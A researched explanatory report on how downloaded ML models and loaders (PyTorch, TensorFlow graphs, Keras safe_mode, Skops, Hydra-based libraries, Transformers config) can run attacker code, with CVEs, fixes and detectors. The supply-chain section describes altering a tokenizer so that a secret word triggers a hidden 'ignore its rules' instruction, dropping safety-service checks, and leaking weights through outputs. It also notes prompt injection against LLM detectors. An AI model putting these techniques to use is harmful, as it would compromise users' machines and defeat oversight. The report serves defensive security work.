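Old versions can stay in use for years. Debian's security record, *CVE-2026-24747*, marks PyTorch 2.6.0 and 1.13.1, packaged in two of the Linux distribution's releases, as vulnerable to the 2026 flaw. Version 1.13.1 also has the old default, so calling `torch.load` without setting `weights_only` runs ordinary pickle.

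A version number isn't always enough to tell whether a copy of PyTorch is vulnerable, because distributions sometimes add a security fix to an old package without adopting the new release, as Debian did for CVE-2025-32434. An engineer may also install the newest inference engine and still get an old PyTorch, if the engine's developers have pinned that version. Conference Intel reports that pinned versions left users of downstream projects exposed long after PyTorch had released its patches.

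## Can an attacker use only the framework's own legitimate operations?

An attacker can do this at least in TensorFlow, where a model can read and write files and send data over a network using the framework's built-in operations. An attacker who builds a model this way needs no pickle stream and no flaw in the loader.

### How a computational graph can do harm

SavedModel, TensorFlow's default format, stores a model's computational graph and its learned values in separate files. Each operation in the graph passes its output to the next. Most operations in an ordinary model multiply and add tensors, but TensorFlow also has operations that access files and the network. A text model may need to read a vocabulary file, a training program has to save its progress to disk, and machines that share a large job need to exchange messages.

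TensorFlow's file and network operations take a file path or a network address as an input, and the model's author can store that input in the graph. Suppose an attacker publishes an image classifier with an extra branch that reads a private file and passes the contents to a network operation. When the victim classifies a picture, TensorFlow returns the correct label but also executes the extra branch, which sends the file's contents to the attacker.

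Malicious code in a pickle file usually runs during loading. According to *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, the published attacks on TensorFlow graphs start later, during inference. An engineer could load such a model on an isolated machine, see nothing unusual and then deploy it. Running one test prediction may also miss the attack because, as Ali and Case (2026) warn in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, malicious code may run only for particular inputs.

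Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, call SavedModel inherently more secure than pickle because it doesn't support direct execution of arbitrary Python. An attacker can't make the model call any Python function they choose from those installed on the victim's machine. However, an attacker who can write files can put code where another program will run it later, so the format makes arbitrary code execution less direct but doesn't prevent it.

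### "TensorFlow models are programs"

TensorFlow's developers warn in their security policy, under the heading "TensorFlow models are programs", that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". Anyone who loads a stranger's graph should assume that the TensorFlow process effectively executes arbitrary code.

A TensorFlow checkpoint contains learned values but no graph, so its risk depends on the program that uses it. If the program builds a file path from text in the checkpoint, the checkpoint's author can influence which file the program opens.

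Like PyTorch's maintainers, TensorFlow's developers don't count harm from an untrusted model as a vulnerability in the framework. Even memory corruption in an operation counts only if an attacker can exploit it through a benign, production-grade model. A graph that steals a file is therefore unlikely to get a CVE or a patch. The developers mainly advise running untrusted models in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. They say there are currently no good ways to detect malicious models.

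This matters most when several customers share a server. TensorFlow's ModelServer combines graphs from several SavedModels and executes them in parallel. If a company lets customers upload their own models to it, each customer can run code inside the shared service, and TensorFlow's security policy makes the company responsible for isolating them. TensorFlow also has a server for distributed jobs that accepts graphs over the network without authentication, so anyone who can connect can use the same operations.

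Treating every untrusted graph as a program is sound advice, but it doesn't tell a defender which operations an attacker would find useful.

### TensorAbuse

In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched TensorFlow 2.15.0 for legitimate operations that an attacker could use, and called the resulting attack TensorAbuse. They first had to find the persistent APIs, because only these reach the victim.

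Zhu and colleagues also had to work out what each API could do. This is difficult because an API's name usually describes only its intended purpose. A function for loading training data, for example, may read any file the process has permission to open. The researchers developed one technique for identifying persistent APIs and another that uses LLMs to analyse and classify the APIs' capabilities.

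The researchers found 1,083 persistent APIs with five main capabilities, including file access and network messaging. A persistent API is not necessarily dangerous. The researchers exploited 20 of the 1,083, though others may also be useful to an attacker. From those 20 they developed five attack primitives, which are building blocks for larger attacks, and four synthetic attacks, which they built themselves rather than found in circulation.

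*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* describes what the four attacks do. The permissions in the last column follow from those descriptions:

| Aim | What the model does | What the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| File leak | Reads a sensitive file, such as a private login key, and sends it to the attacker | Permission to read the file, and an outgoing connection |
| IP exposure | Contacts the attacker's server, which reveals the victim's network address | An outgoing connection |
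| Code execution | Creates a Python file that takes the place of a widely used library | Permission to write where Python looks for libraries |
| Shell access | Adds the attacker's key to those the machine accepts for remote login, and sends the username to the attacker | Permission to change login settings, an outgoing connection, and a login service the attacker can reach |

The last two attacks remain a threat after the model stops running. In the code-execution attack, the attacker's code runs when a Python program imports the fake library, which may happen after the victim has stopped using the model. Deleting the model wouldn't remove the fake library or the login key.

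Zhu and colleagues tested Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the model scanner ModelScan on four attacks, and none of the three detected any of them. The test shows a gap in those services at the time, but four specially made models aren't enough to estimate a detection rate for malicious graphs in general.

The gap probably comes partly from how scanners choose what to flag. Ali and Case explain that ModelScan can inspect SavedModels but relies on denylists of unsafe functions, imports and operators, which may omit an operation intended for loading datasets. Scanners can't block every operation that might be misused, because harmless models depend on many of them.

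Zhu and colleagues proposed looking at how a model uses an operation. In Ali and Case's summary, a scanner would parse the graph, pick out exploitable operations and inspect their parameters, such as file paths and network addresses. It could then accept an operation that opens the model's own vocabulary file but flag the same operation if it opens a private key.

The researchers reported their findings to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan, and were still working with them on the problem at publication. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 301* documents a commercial scanner's rule for SavedModels that use standard TensorFlow operators on files. The operator in its example is easy for a scanner to flag because the name makes its purpose obvious.

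Two other groups have since run the TensorAbuse attacks. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* reports that its monitoring tool detected all four examples from the original project's public repository during inference. Ali and Case also detected all four with their tool, ModelShield. Both tools run the model and monitor its effects on the computer, so these results are good evidence that the attacks work outside the original laboratory.

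Keras's TFSMLayer loads an external SavedModel as part of a Keras model, so users can be exposed to malicious graphs without opening a SavedModel themselves. *Lifecycle-Aware* reproduced all four TensorAbuse attacks through this layer and found that it effectively bypassed Keras's safe mode. In response to the researchers' private report, the Keras team confirmed the problem and said it already knew about it.

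### A search by an LLM agent

Nabeel and Starov, two security researchers at Palo Alto Networks, searched a later version, TensorFlow 2.18.0. Their paper starts from four "core functions" that malware needs:

- reading files
- writing files
- sending data over a network
- receiving data over a network

They looked for persistent APIs that offer one of these functions even though it isn't their obvious purpose. Some of these APIs exist for debugging or printing, so a scanner that checks names against a list might not flag them.

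They used an LLM agent for the search, which repeatedly chooses a step, uses a tool and reads the result. The agent had the library's full source code and four tools. One parses a source file and checks whether TensorFlow would save a given function with a model. Another checks whether the function could serve one of the four purposes. The other two look up the official documentation and search the web, where bug reports and tutorials may reveal behaviour that the documentation omits.

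For each function it finds, the agent describes how an attacker might misuse it and writes sample code. The code did not always work, which Nabeel and Starov attribute to how rarely programmers use these functions, and they recommend that a person check the samples. They list seven functions that they verified by hand, covering all four purposes, but give no total to compare with the 1,083 APIs in the earlier study.

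They then built two demonstrations around a toy linear regression model, which multiplies its input by a single learned number. The first reads a secret file and sends it to the attacker's server before returning the correct product. The second downloads a malicious program to the victim's machine. None of the functions they found runs a program directly, so the second demonstration makes the victim's command shell run the file the next time the shell starts.

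Both demonstrations have a problem because they use `tf.py_function`, a TensorFlow wrapper that lets a graph call an ordinary Python function. In the wrapper's documentation, *tf.py_function*, the developers warn that TensorFlow does not save the body of the wrapped function in the graph, and they advise against using the wrapper in any model that someone will restore in a different environment. The operation also has to run in the same process as the Python program that called it.

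A victim who downloaded either model would therefore receive the file and network operations but not the Python function that connects them. In the first demonstration, that function converts the file's contents into text before the network operation sends them. In the second, it handles the downloaded program before the model saves it. On the victim's computer, the first model would probably fail before sending the file, and the second before saving the malicious program. As published, the demonstrations should work only in a process that still has these functions in memory, which would normally be the attacker's own.

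The two demonstrations are weak evidence that an attacker can use the newly listed functions against someone who downloads a model, though an attacker might be able to replace the missing Python function with operations that TensorFlow does save. The flaw doesn't undermine TensorAbuse, whose attacks other researchers have run.

Nabeel and Starov also propose a detector for models that have passed the usual scanners. It extracts the graph and uses an LLM to examine it in three steps. The LLM first identifies every operation that could serve one of the four purposes, taking its parameters into account. It then looks for suspicious sequences, such as listing a directory, reading a file and sending data over a network. Finally, it judges whether the scanned model is malicious and explains why.

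The second step is the most useful part of the idea because harmless models often read files, but reading a file and sending it to an unknown server is much harder to explain. Nabeel and Starov report no detection rate, false-alarm rate or test on real models. They also claim that existing scanners miss these attacks, but the paper includes no scanner test to support this. They attribute the scanners' weakness to difficulty with semantic analysis (working out what operations do) and with tracing how data moves between operations.

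The proposal has two further risks. The detector loads the model to extract its graph, although TensorFlow's developers say untrusted graphs should be loaded in a sandbox. The attacker also controls the names and text stored in the graph and could try to use them for prompt injection against the LLM that inspects it.

### Changing the framework while it runs

The attacks described so far come in a model file and affect the victim's computer. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) describes an attack that comes in a software package and weakens the model instead. The attacker contributes code to one of the many open-source packages that a framework or application depends on. When the program runs, this code alters other parts of it.

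Python makes this fairly easy. All the packages in a Python program share the same memory, and Python lets one package replace another's functions. A small package that an engineer has never heard of can change how PyTorch works for the whole application. If the application calls one of that package's functions, the package can also read and change the calling function's local variables.

Gao and colleagues describe several things an attacker could do with this access. For an LLM, the attacker could alter the tokenizer so that it adds a hidden instruction to each prompt for the model to ignore its rules when the user includes a secret word. Filters that inspect the user's message before it reaches the tokenizer would miss the added text. If the application sends prompts to a separate safety service, the attacker could drop the request or replace the prompt with a harmless one.

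The attacker could also steal a model through its normal output. For an image generator, the altered code could hide the weights in the least significant bits of each picture. A 256-by-256 colour image can hold 24 kilobytes this way, so copying a two-gigabyte model would take more than 80,000 images. An altered LLM could return its weights as text. Neither method needs an unusual network connection, because the stolen data leaves in ordinary replies.

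A malicious package can run any Python code, so the attacker already has arbitrary code execution. But Gao and colleagues' attacker avoids sensitive system calls and unexpected network traffic. A tool that monitors for those signs, as ModelShield does for malicious model files, could miss a package that only changes variables in memory.

The paper demonstrates the technique with short code examples and does not measure how often it would succeed against deployed services. The attacker also has to get the code past a package's reviewers. Having many dependencies adds to the risk. Gao and colleagues count 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Hugging Face's Transformers library, compared with 14 for Requests, a popular Python library for web connections. A normal installation may need fewer, because many machine-learning packages are optional.

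They propose searching the source code of every dependency for attempts to overwrite another package's functions or variables. Few packages have a good reason to do this, so a security engineer could review the ones that do, with help from someone who understands attacks on models. They think integrity checks inside the running program are infeasible, because the malicious package could alter the checks too. A separate process could inspect the program's memory, but they consider this too complicated.

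Gao and colleagues also studied how much attention developers pay to supply-chain security. They collected 549,635 issues and proposed code changes from 50 popular machine-learning projects on GitHub and used two LLMs to identify those that mentioned relevant safeguards. In a manual check of 200 proposed changes, the LLMs had flagged 97.8% of the relevant ones, and 78.9% of the changes they flagged were relevant.

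The share was 1.4% for PyTorch, 1.8% for TensorFlow and 0.9% for Keras. It was higher for many projects built on these frameworks, including 4.3% for PyTorch Lightning. A project's share can be low because it receives many ordinary bug reports, but PyTorch Lightning and Keras had similar totals. The researchers found a similar spread among 50 popular Linux-related projects, so machine-learning developers don't seem unusually careless. The researchers argue that these developers need a higher standard than others because attackers can also target their models.

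### How much of this applies to LLMs

A TensorAbuse attack is unlikely to arrive in a downloaded LLM. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models of all kinds uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between late March and early May 2026. Only 0.8% of them, about 1,200, were TensorFlow or Keras models, while 93.0% were PyTorch models. PyTorch weight files and safetensors files contain no TensorFlow graph to execute. An LLM service may still be exposed if it uses a TensorFlow model for another task, such as filtering messages.

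TorchScript is the closest PyTorch equivalent to a TensorFlow graph, because its files are programs too. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* reports an attempt to recreate the four TensorAbuse attacks through CVE-2025-32434, the flaw that let TorchScript files avoid the `weights_only` restriction. The attempt reproduced only part of the shell-access attack, by writing to the file of accepted login keys, and none of the other three. This suggests that the flaw gave an attacker fewer capabilities than a TensorFlow graph does. However, Zhou and Song reported remote code execution through the same flaw, so the difference may not protect a victim.

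ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, also stores a computational graph and made up 3.1% of the models in Ali and Case's scan. An attacker could misuse an ONNX model in the same way only if the software that runs it offers operations that can access files or the network. The two searches for persistent APIs covered only TensorFlow, so their findings can't be applied to ONNX or to PyTorch's `.pt2` export format. Ali and Case's test of 29 published evasion variants included only 25 pickle-based variants and the four TensorFlow attacks, so it doesn't settle the question either.

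The attack Gao and colleagues describe applies more directly to LLMs because it doesn't depend on the model's format. Any package installed with PyTorch or the inference engine could alter the tokenizer or the model's output, even if the weights are in safetensors.

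## Do data-only formats and "safe" loading modes stop it?

Data-only formats and safe loading modes stop the simplest attacks, but a data-only file can still make code run if the loader uses the data to decide which classes and functions to call. Researchers found this weakness repeatedly in Keras during 2025 and 2026, even with `safe_mode` on, and also in libraries that load their weights from safetensors.

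### How a JSON file becomes code

JSON can express only text, numbers, lists and a few other simple values, so reading a JSON file doesn't run any code. The risk comes when a framework uses descriptions of objects in the file to create those objects in Python.

A `.keras` model file is a ZIP archive containing a `config.json` file that describes the model. According to Keras' *Serialization utilities*, an entry in this description can give a Python module, a class in that module and the settings for the class. One example in the documentation gives the module `keras.optimizers`, the class `Adam` and settings that include a learning rate of 0.001. Keras finds the class and uses the settings to create an optimizer, which adjusts the model's weights during training. Entries can contain other entries, so Keras repeats this process until it has rebuilt the whole model.

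Loading a Keras configuration is close to what pickle does. In a pickle stream, GLOBAL looks up a function by name and REDUCE calls it, while in a Keras configuration two text fields supply the name and Keras's code makes the call. If Keras accepts any name, an attacker has nearly the same choice of functions as in a pickle file, though with some limits on the arguments.

Keras can run an attacker's chosen function while loading a model, whereas the published attacks on TensorFlow graphs require the victim to use the model. A Keras file can describe a model as a graph of connected layers, and JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras "Safe Mode" Actually Safe?* (2025) explains that Keras can execute layers while it rebuilds such a graph.

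A data-based format is much safer when it limits files to a short, fixed list of options. Digregorio and colleagues give the example of XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, whose JSON files contain no code because the library supplies the structure that every XGBoost model shares. ONNX limits a model to predefined operators, which they say makes arbitrary code execution unlikely. ONNX is less flexible, though. Developers can't convert many models to it from scikit-learn, a popular library for traditional machine learning, and it suits running a model better than training it.

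### What safe mode checks

A Keras model can include a Lambda layer, which can hold any Python function. When a developer saves the model, Keras can store the function's compiled code in the file. The CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) warned that Keras versions before 2.13 loaded this code without any check.

Keras 2.13 added `safe_mode`, which is on by default and stops loading with an error when Keras finds an entry marked as embedded Python code. But a Lambda layer can also refer to a function already installed on the machine. Such an entry contains no embedded code, so the original check let it through.

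Until 2025, no CVE covered the `.keras` format or `safe_mode`. This absence was weak evidence that the protection worked, because Keras's developers had fixed at least one related problem without an advisory. According to Digregorio and colleagues, someone reported in February 2024 that Keras would load unsafe pickled data from a rarely used type of weight file. The bug bounty platform appears to have rejected the report, but the developers changed the code in January 2025.

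### Five flaws and their repairs

The first CVE for safe mode was CVE-2025-1550. Keras didn't check which module an entry referred to, and it made no further checks if the name resolved to a function instead of a class. An attacker could put an ordinary Python function where Keras expected a layer and supply its arguments through the connections between layers. One such function starts other programs, so the attacker could use it to run any command on the victim's machine.

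Keras 3.9, released in March 2025, introduced an allowlist that lets the loader import objects only from Keras and three related packages. Corgea's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading*, a copy of the Keras team's advisory, also recommends loading models only from trusted sources. Public records of the flaw are inconsistent. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions from 3.0.0 up to but not including 3.8.0 as vulnerable, so a reader could wrongly conclude that 3.8.0 was safe.

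The allowlist still permitted Keras's own functions, some of which an attacker can misuse. JFrog pointed this out on 12 March 2025, eight days after the date it gives for the 3.9 release. Its example was a Keras utility that downloads a file from a given address to a given folder. A malicious model could use it to add the attacker's key to those the machine accepts for remote login. Neither safe mode nor the new allowlist would block this, because the model contains no Python code and the utility belongs to an approved package.

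This flaw became CVE-2025-8747. OSV's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* (2025) lists Keras versions 3.0.0 through 3.10.0 as vulnerable. It appeared in August, five months after JFrog's article.

Digregorio and colleagues found a more direct way to reuse Keras's functions (CVE-2025-9906). During loading, a model file could call an internal Keras function that turns safe mode off. The file could then make Keras load a second model and run the Python code embedded in it, even though the user had asked for safe mode.

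Version 3.11.0 fixed both problems, but accounts of the fix differ. Digregorio and colleagues write that Keras began requiring any object it takes from an imported module to be a type it can save, such as a layer. It also blocked several internal utilities by name. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) describes a fix that applies safe mode before Keras reads the file's configuration and prevents the configuration from changing that setting. Both accounts could be true, since a rule about object types would also stop a file from calling a function that changes settings.

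CVE-2025-9905 is a flaw in how Keras loads models saved in HDF5, an older format it still supports. These files usually end in `.h5`. Keras never passed the `safe_mode` setting to the code that reads them, so any Python code in a Lambda layer ran without warning, even when the user had turned safe mode on.

Keras's documentation did say that the setting applied only to the newer format, and the CERT Coordination Center had made the same point in 2024, but the warning was easy to miss. According to OSV's advisory on CVE-2025-9905 (2025), the person who reported the flaw asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they expected to happen. None thought Keras would ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

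The report suggested that Keras stop with an error when a user loads an old file in safe mode. Version 3.11.3 went further and applied safe mode, including the restrictions added in 3.11.0, to HDF5 files.

By then, another flaw had appeared in `TorchModuleWrapper`, a Keras class that wraps a PyTorch model. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) explains that the class's configuration could include a pickled PyTorch object written as text, which the class loaded with `weights_only` off. Checks on names and types wouldn't reject the class, because it is a legitimate Keras layer. HiddenLayer reported the flaw on 30 July 2025, Keras published a fix on 13 August, and HiddenLayer disclosed the flaw publicly in October.

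An engineer who updated Keras to fix one flaw could therefore still be exposed to others:

| Keras version | CVE-2025-1550 | CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | CVE-2025-9905 | PyTorch wrapper flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0.0 to 3.8.0 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not affected |
| 3.9.0 to 3.10.0 | Fixed | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not affected |
| 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 | Fixed | Fixed | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
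| 3.11.3 and later | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed for normal model loading |

Many users didn't update quickly. Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads in the three weeks after the release of 3.9.0. The new version was downloaded most, followed by two versions from 2023, 2.15.0 with 1.1 million downloads and 2.13.1 with 900,000. Automated systems can download the same package many times, so these figures don't show how many people were exposed.

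### Safe mode after the 2025 repairs

Researchers were still finding gaps in 2026. OSV's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026) lists the CVE for TFSMLayer, a Keras layer that can load an outside TensorFlow graph even when safe mode is on.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) describes a logic error in Keras 3.14.0. Some Keras functions can rebuild a layer or copy a model outside the normal loading process, where safe mode has not been set. Keras treated the missing value as "off" and accepted embedded Python code. An application that rebuilt layers from a stranger's configuration could therefore run the stranger's code even if no one had disabled safe mode. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists a similar problem with the PyTorch wrapper in Keras 3.15.0, again when a program calls the class directly.

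Several other advisories on GitLab's list concern data theft rather than code execution. A malicious weight file could make Keras read another file on the victim's computer and copy its contents into the model's tensors. Someone who later received the model's output or a saved copy of the model might recover the file's contents. Safe mode didn't prevent this because it covers how Keras rebuilds objects but not how it reads weights.

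Researchers probably looked harder for flaws in Keras after the first bypass became public, so the longer list doesn't necessarily mean that Keras is becoming less safe. The repairs also made attacks more difficult. In 3.8.0 an attacker could use almost any suitable function on the machine, whereas in later versions the attacker needs one that Keras approved by mistake or a loading path that the developers overlooked. But these mistakes are so varied that the latest version probably still has some.

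### When the loader checks one thing and uses another

Even a careful review by the user can fail, as Skops shows. Hugging Face introduced this library for sharing scikit-learn models in 2022 as a secure alternative to pickle. A `.skops` file is a ZIP archive with a JSON description of the model. Before loading it, the user has Skops list any types in the file that aren't trusted by default, reviews them and approves the acceptable ones by name. Loading stops if the file contains a type that is neither trusted by default nor approved by the user.

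Digregorio and colleagues found two cases in which Skops checked different names from the ones it used. In the first, CVE-2025-54413, an entry for an object's method had fields for a module, a class and the method. Skops checked the module and class but used the method field, which it didn't check, to decide what to access. A file could show the user a harmless type, such as Python's `int`, while directing Skops from a legitimate object to functions that run arbitrary code.

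In CVE-2025-54412, the entry was supposed to refer to a function in one particular Python module. Skops checked a name made from two fields, but then ignored the module field and always took the function from the expected module. A user might approve what looked like part of a scikit-learn model, and Skops would call something else.

Skops 0.12.0 fixed both flaws. For methods, the checked module and class must now match the actual object, and the list shown to the user includes the method. For the second kind of entry, the module field must contain the name of the module Skops actually uses.

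The researchers found a third flaw in the function that creates a model card. If the model file wasn't a valid ZIP archive, Skops silently opened it with joblib, a loader based on pickle. An attacker could bypass all the checks by giving a pickle file the `.skops` extension. Since version 0.13.0, users have to allow pickle explicitly.

LLM operators rarely need Skops, but they do the same kind of review whenever they approve a type that a loader has flagged. The review protects them only if the type name they see is the one the loader will use.

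### Model settings that choose Python objects

Palo Alto Networks found a related weakness in three libraries that build models from settings stored alongside the weights:

- NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for generative AI and other models
- Uni2TS, which Salesforce uses for forecasting models
- FlexTok, an image-processing library from researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL

All three libraries used Hydra, a configuration library maintained by Meta. Hydra takes the name of a class and some settings, and creates the object. The libraries' developers wanted it to create parts of their own models, but they seem to have overlooked that Hydra accepts the name of any callable, including ordinary functions. Someone who altered a model's settings could therefore choose a function for Hydra to call and the arguments to pass to it.

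A `.nemo` file is an archive that contains the weights and a separate settings file. NeMo passed the settings to Hydra without checking them, before it started to build the model. Palo Alto Networks believes this weakness had existed since at least 2020. PyTorch's restrictions on the weight file did not prevent the attack, because the attacker's instructions were in the settings. In January 2026, Hugging Face had more than 700 models in NeMo format.

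Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from safetensors files. Uni2TS used an optional feature of Hugging Face's software to process part of `config.json`, then passed that part to Hydra. FlexTok could also read its settings from a small section of the safetensors file that holds text about the model. The safetensors loader treats this section as plain text, but FlexTok converted the text into lists and other values and passed them to Hydra. A safetensors file could therefore lead to code execution, even though the format and its loader worked as intended.

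All three groups of developers fixed the problem after Palo Alto Networks contacted them in April 2025:

| Library | Where the unsafe settings could be | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo | The settings file in a `.nemo` archive | NeMo 2.3.2 checks each name, including nested ones, and then checks the object that the name leads to |
| Uni2TS | `config.json` | An allowlist limits which modules the settings can use |
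| FlexTok | `config.json` or the text section of a safetensors file | An allowlist limits which classes Hydra can create, and FlexTok reads the settings as YAML, another plain-text format |

NeMo's second check examines the object itself after finding it, because Python can reach the same function under several names, and a name that begins with an approved package may lead to a function from somewhere else. Hydra's developers wrote a denylist that blocks the names of known dangerous functions, but Palo Alto Networks considers it trivial to evade, and Hydra's documentation warns users not to rely on it. As of January 2026, the denylist wasn't yet part of a Hydra release.

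Palo Alto Networks had seen no attacks that used these flaws as of December 2025. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* repeats this finding, although its headline says "hacked". Palo Alto Networks sells a product that it says can detect files that exploit the flaws, so it has some commercial interest in people taking the danger seriously. But its evidence for the flaws is good, because all three groups of developers changed their code, and NVIDIA and Salesforce issued CVEs.

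It is less clear how many other libraries have the same problem. Palo Alto Networks counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face in October 2025, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Some of those may not be vulnerable, because using Hydra is safe if the settings come from the developer.

The risk comes from extra software that treats some values in a model's `config.json` file as names to import or call. Most LLMs come with this file, and it doesn't create the risk when the model uses a class from one of Hugging Face's core libraries. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reports that even after NeMo's repair, importing a malicious model into it could still run an attacker's code without a warning. NVIDIA's framework received another CVE for this flaw, CVE-2025-33236, with a score of 7.8.

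### Is a failure of safe mode a vulnerability?

Google's security specialists and the Keras team gave different answers, and the disagreement began before the 2025 flaws. Google told the CERT Coordination Center that the problem with Lambda layers wasn't a vulnerability because TensorFlow's documentation already warned about untrusted models. CERT and its partners published a CVE anyway to give users a clear reason to move to version 2.13. They doubted that everyone who downloads models understands that a model can do more than calculate a prediction.

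When Digregorio and colleagues reported that Keras ignored safe mode for HDF5 files, Google's team marked the issue "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" (a protection whose failure the developer accepts as a vulnerability). It explained that it had changed its view after the flaws involving Keras's own functions and didn't think a truly safe mode was possible for this kind of loading in Python. It also suggested that "safe_mode" might be a poor name.

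Google's team added that it didn't speak for Keras's developers. The developers accepted the report and fixed the flaw. Google also assigned the flaw a CVE, so it is publicly recorded as a vulnerability even though Google's own team had declined to fix it.

Google has the better argument about what users can expect, since later bypasses support its prediction that safe mode would remain unreliable. But that unreliability doesn't justify leaving known holes open. Someone who loads an old file with safe mode on has asked for protection that Keras can provide, and the fix in 3.11.3 blocks an attack that takes almost no skill.

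Companies that load other people's models may never get a fix or an advisory for a flaw outside a security boundary. Keras's documentation has become more cautious and now describes safe mode as protection against code stored inside the model file, with a warning that it doesn't isolate the model from the local Python environment. The same page gives conflicting defaults for safe mode, showing it as on in the function's definition but describing it as off in the text below.

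### How the word "safe" affects users

Digregorio and colleagues also tested whether these settings change how people feel about loading a stranger's model. They recruited 62 participants through social media and by contacting professionals directly, without telling them that the survey was about security. The results cover the 53 who had loaded or shared models before. Of these, 33 specialized in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity and 11 in related fields.

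Participants saw four short programs that load a shared model and rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10. The two Keras programs differed only in whether `safe_mode` was on. The two PyTorch programs differed in `weights_only`, and participants learned that turning it on would require them to get the model's code separately. They could also give reasons for any discomfort.

| Program | Average comfort | Concerned about arbitrary code execution |
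|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode` off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode` on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (24.5%) |

Some of this extra comfort is justified, because both settings block real attacks. But the participants seem to have trusted safe mode too much. Only four of the 44 people outside cybersecurity still worried about code execution when safe mode was on. Even among the nine cybersecurity specialists, five didn't mention this risk.

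Participants were also more comfortable with unrestricted PyTorch loading than with Keras when safe mode was off, although both can run arbitrary code. The names may explain part of this difference, since turning off "safe mode" sounds dangerous, while turning off "weights only" sounds like a choice about what to load. The researchers suggest another reason why `weights_only` had a smaller effect: having to find the model's code separately may have felt like a new risk.

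The researchers call the results indicative because the sample was small. Their statistical tests show that chance is unlikely to explain the changes in comfort among these participants, but can't show that other practitioners would answer the same way. People who respond to a survey on social media may differ from engineers who deploy models at work. The participants also rated programs that differed by one visible setting, which may have drawn their attention to it. A comfort rating also doesn't show what someone would do with a real file.

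Of the 53 respondents, 39 said that using a hub that scans uploaded models would make them more comfortable. But when the researchers uploaded two of their malicious Skops files to Hugging Face, the site labelled both "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format.

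## What else in a downloaded LLM repository can run code?

The configuration, Python files and chat template in an LLM repository can each lead to code execution, even if the weights are in a safe format. Whether they do depends on the software that loads them, which is usually Hugging Face's Transformers library or an inference engine that uses parts of it.

### What `from_pretrained` does

A programmer loads a model by passing its name to `from_pretrained`. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* and Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, trace what Hugging Face's libraries do next. For an LLM, the steps are roughly these:

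| Step | What the software does | What the publisher controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the configuration | Downloads `config.json` and turns its fields into a Python object | Every field in the file |
| 2. Choose the classes | Finds a class in the library that fits the model type, or finds that the repository supplies its own | The model type and any reference to custom code |
| 3. Fetch optional Python files | Downloads and executes the custom code, if the user has allowed it | All of that code |
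| 4. Load the weights | Builds the model and copies in the numbers | The numbers and the file format |
| 5. Load the tokenizer and chat template | Reads the tokenizer files and keeps the template for later use | The vocabulary and the template |

Programmers often load the tokenizer with a separate call, so the last step may come earlier. The software runs the template only when it formats a conversation.

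Only step 3 is supposed to run the publisher's Python code. Storing the weights in safetensors makes step 4 safer, but any code from the first three steps has already run by then.

### What `trust_remote_code` is meant to control

The `trust_remote_code` setting, which is off by default, must be on for step 3 to run. New designs such as DeepSeek-R1's need it because the library may not have a class for them yet. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, has the same setting. Diffusers includes many ready-made pipelines, which connect the parts of a model, but some repositories need their own.

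When Diffusers finds custom code and the setting is off, it stops with an error. The message names the Python file, links to it, and explains how to allow the code. The user can turn the setting on without reading the file.

According to Pluto Security, security guides recommend leaving this setting off, companies write policies about it, and automated tools search programs for places that turn it on. These precautions work only if no code from a repository runs while the setting is off. In 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in Transformers, Diffusers and vLLM that allowed such code to run anyway.

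### A configuration value that led to code in Transformers

CVE-2026-4372 let a publisher run Python code by adding one text value to `config.json`. After setting a few known fields, such as the vocabulary size, Transformers copied every remaining field onto a Python object, including any meant only for the library's internal use.

One internal field selected the software for attention, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on the others. The field was harmless until it became connected to a feature, available since March 2025, that lets Transformers download attention kernels (small programs optimized for GPUs) from Hugging Face as Python packages. If the field contained text formatted like a repository name, Transformers downloaded the package from that repository and imported it. Python runs a package's startup code during import, so the package's author could run any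 code before `from_pretrained` returned the model.

As precautions, Transformers replaced the public version of the attention setting with the caller's own choice when it loaded a configuration, and removed the internal version when it saved one. But it didn't remove the internal version during loading, when the file might come from an attacker. The `trust_remote_code` check didn't prevent this because it didn't cover kernels. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting had failed similarly because it didn't restrict the code path that loaded TorchScript files.

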